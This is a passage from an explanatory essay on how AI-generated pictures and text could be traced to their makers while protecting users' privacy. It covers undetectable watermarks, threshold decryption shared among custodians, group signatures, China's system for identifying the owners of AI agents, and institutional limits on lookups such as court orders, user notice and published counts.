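### Why undetectable marks stop only outsiders

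An undetectable watermark leaves no pattern that a practical computer program could find without the key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) is the basis for several such marks. The software produces a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, and uses it to guide the model's random choices. Someone with the key can recover most of the bits from the output and recognize the string, even after some damage.

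This should stop a stranger from training software to recognize Alice's texts, though Aremu and colleagues proposed it in 2026 only as an untested hypothesis. It can't stop the provider or a police force with the keys from recognizing her texts, because they need to recognize the mark to use it.

Aremu and colleagues also warn that a weaker property, preserving the model's probabilities for any single output, may not protect an author across many outputs. Suppose Alice's key always makes the model choose "fast" over "quick" after a certain phrase. One essay would look normal, since half of all users would get the same word, but across fifty essays the repeated choice would be noticeable.

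### Sharing the power to identify

The provider could instead encrypt Alice's account number so that no single organization can read it:

1. Five custodians, perhaps the provider, a court, a privacy regulator, a press-freedom group and a victims' charity, create a public key together. Each keeps one share of the matching private key.
2. When Alice makes a picture, software encrypts her account number with the public key. It adds fresh randomness, so her next picture gets a completely different code. Without this step, the code would work like a fixed account number.
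3. An investigator sends the code to the custodians. Each one who agrees performs part of the decryption with its own share.
4. Any three partial results together reveal the account number. Two reveal nothing.

The shares work like points on a curve. In a simpler version that needs two of three custodians, the secret might be 7, where the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. The custodians receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point is consistent with any secret. Real systems use huge numbers, and the custodians never reassemble the private key.

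This kind of decryption is well established. *Cloud-based Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Consumption for Sharing Economy* (2020), for example, describes how users of a sharing service could use it. *Privacy-preserving server-supported decryption* (2024) notes that a server helping with ordinary threshold decryption learns how often somebody opens each code. That is a privacy problem for a digital identity wallet, but it helps here because every custodian can count the lookups.

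The main obstacle is the code's size. With common elliptic-curve encryption, it takes roughly 512 bits, twice the largest payload tested with InvisMark. The provider can avoid this problem by hiding only a short request identifier in the picture and storing that identifier with the encrypted account number in the account table. A hacker who steals the table then gets only encrypted account numbers.

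But a dishonest provider can defeat the arrangement. It sees Alice log in, so it can secretly keep an ordinary table as well. It can also encrypt Bob's number instead of hers, and the custodians will then decrypt the number correctly but identify the wrong user.

Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI-generated pictures or text, but China has built a related one for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and creates a reference number. The State Information Center, a separate government body, receives the number without the name and records which agents are linked to that number. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority has to get the number from the Center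 and then the name from the Ministry.

Shops and platforms that deal with the agent never learn who owns it, and a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of the link. However, only law and organization separate the agencies. He and colleagues, some of whom work for agencies involved in the project, concede that nothing technical stops an improper request and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They also accept that encryption with several custodians would resist abuse better, though they expect the state to appoint the custodians in practice.

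### Signing as a member of a group

A group signature lets Alice prove that a paying customer approved a picture without revealing which customer. Her device creates a secret, and an organization called the issuer certifies her as a member without learning that secret. Her device can then sign pictures. Anyone can check that a member signed a picture, but only a named authority, the opener, can find out which member.

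Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) list anonymity, traceability and non-frameability among the standard security goals. Non-frameability means that nobody without Alice's secret can produce a signature that traces to her, even if the issuer and opener work together. This is the strongest protection against a false accusation by the provider, because the secret never leaves Alice's device.

An ordinary signature from the provider doesn't make harmful users traceable while keeping others anonymous. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a watermark for AI-generated images, contains user information signed by the company that runs the generator, so one customer can't make a picture look like another's. But the company could itself sign a mark that falsely implicates a customer, and outsiders can look up the user information in its database, so users would have no anonymity.

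Several systems hide signatures in content, but none appears to use group signatures for AI outputs. *README* (2025) can hide 4,096 bits in an image and signs a perceptual hash, a short description of the picture that survives small changes. This ties the signature to that picture, so a forger can't move it to another one. *MetaSeal* (2025) hides a signature in an image as a structured visual pattern. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* includes a design for text, in which software signs what the model has written so far and hides the signature in the words that follow.

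*README* puts the minimum size of a digital signature at 2,048 bits. That is right for a common older type, but the elliptic-curve signatures that *MetaSeal* gives as an example need only about 512. Group signatures are longer because they must also hide the signer. A well-known compact design, published in 2004 by Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, needs 1,533 bits. A signature of that size could fit in *README*'s images, but not in an email.

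An AI service would also have to change how customers log in and pay. If Alice logs in under her own name and pays by card, the provider knows who made the request, whatever signature is on the picture. She would have to use the group signature to log in as well. If her device receives the finished picture before signing it, she can also keep an unsigned copy. But if the device signs only a hash that the provider sends, a dishonest provider can send the hash of an incriminating picture and get a genuine signature on it.

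An ordinary group signature gives Alice no anonymity against the opener, so Emura et al. (2019) add a second authority, the admitter. The opener can identify a signer only after the admitter approves that specific message, and the admitter can't identify anyone. A judge acting as admitter could approve tracing one threatening picture without exposing the sender of any other. Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa let the signer choose which of several openers can identify them. That would suit a dissident who distrusts one government, but a blackmailer could choose the least cooperative opener.

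Designers of encrypted messaging face the same conflict. In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn that tools for tracing abuse can also support mass surveillance. One response is to keep users anonymous until others have reported a set number of their messages, though a limit of three, for example, would also protect someone who makes a single fake nude. Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp (2025), in *k-Anonymous Group Signatures*, reduce the computing this approach requires. With a million signatures and a limit of three, tracing takes on the order of a million steps, compared with a billion billion in some earlier designs. In exchange, they give up the guarantee that nobody can link two signatures by the same person.

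A different kind of group signature lets the authority trace a message only if it is on a list of known illegal content. This limits surveillance if people can trust whoever controls the list. The method would rarely help with AI-generated pictures, which are usually new and so not on any list.

### Rules for looking up a name

Most proposed attribution marks have none of these cryptographic protections. *QuantileMark* (2026), for example, presents a text watermark whose identifier only the provider can read. It describes this as better for privacy, but that leaves users dependent on the provider's policies. Institutional rules can limit the provider's power, though they work less well when the provider or the government is the threat:

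| Rule | If the provider is compromised | If the state is coercive |
|---|---|---|
| A court order for every lookup | An insider or hacker can search without one | A judge under government control may approve anything |
| Notice to the user | An insider won't send one | The state can forbid it |
| Published counts of lookups | The provider's count will leave out secret searches, but outside custodians can count openings themselves | The state can censor the count, except from custodians abroad |
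| Limits on retention | Records deleted before the break-in are safe | Records deleted before the order are safe, until a new law requires companies to keep them |
| A right to contest | It works only if some evidence lies outside the provider's control | It needs independent judges |

Custodians can help enforce these rules. If opening a code requires three of five custodians, each can insist on seeing the court order before using its share. A corrupt employee at the provider then can't skip that step, unless the provider has kept a secret table.

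Notice matters because Alice can't contest a lookup she doesn't know about. A court could delay the notice during an investigation and require it afterward. China's agent system doesn't notify people when a legal authority identifies them, and neither agency knows that it has helped to identify somebody. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can combine the two logs to review the whole lookup. He and colleagues suggest giving such a body access to both logs, although it could then connect agents to people itself.

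Published counts of lookups are better at exposing mass searches than a single abuse. A jump from 600 lookups to 60,000 would be obvious, but one improper search for a journalist's source would go unnoticed in the total. Breaking the figures down by court and type of crime would help, as would reporting how many lookups led to charges.

To contest a match, Alice would need the marked file, the details of the match and her account history. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends against treating a text watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes case. A law could make that binding, so that a prosecutor couldn't charge Alice on a watermark alone. Aremu and colleagues want limits on account tracing similar to those the EU's code of practice already sets on purpose, retention and access for detection services. They also say rules should specify who may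 authorize repeated searches and whether police may keep the record of which key belongs to which user.

A coercive state is the hardest case. The provider could choose custodians in several countries, so that no single government could compel enough of them to trace a user. But a custodian that refuses a dictatorship's request may also refuse or delay one from a blackmail victim's local police. If all accounts share one key, the marks on existing content can't show the state which account produced it, but the state could secretly order the provider to start giving every account its own key.
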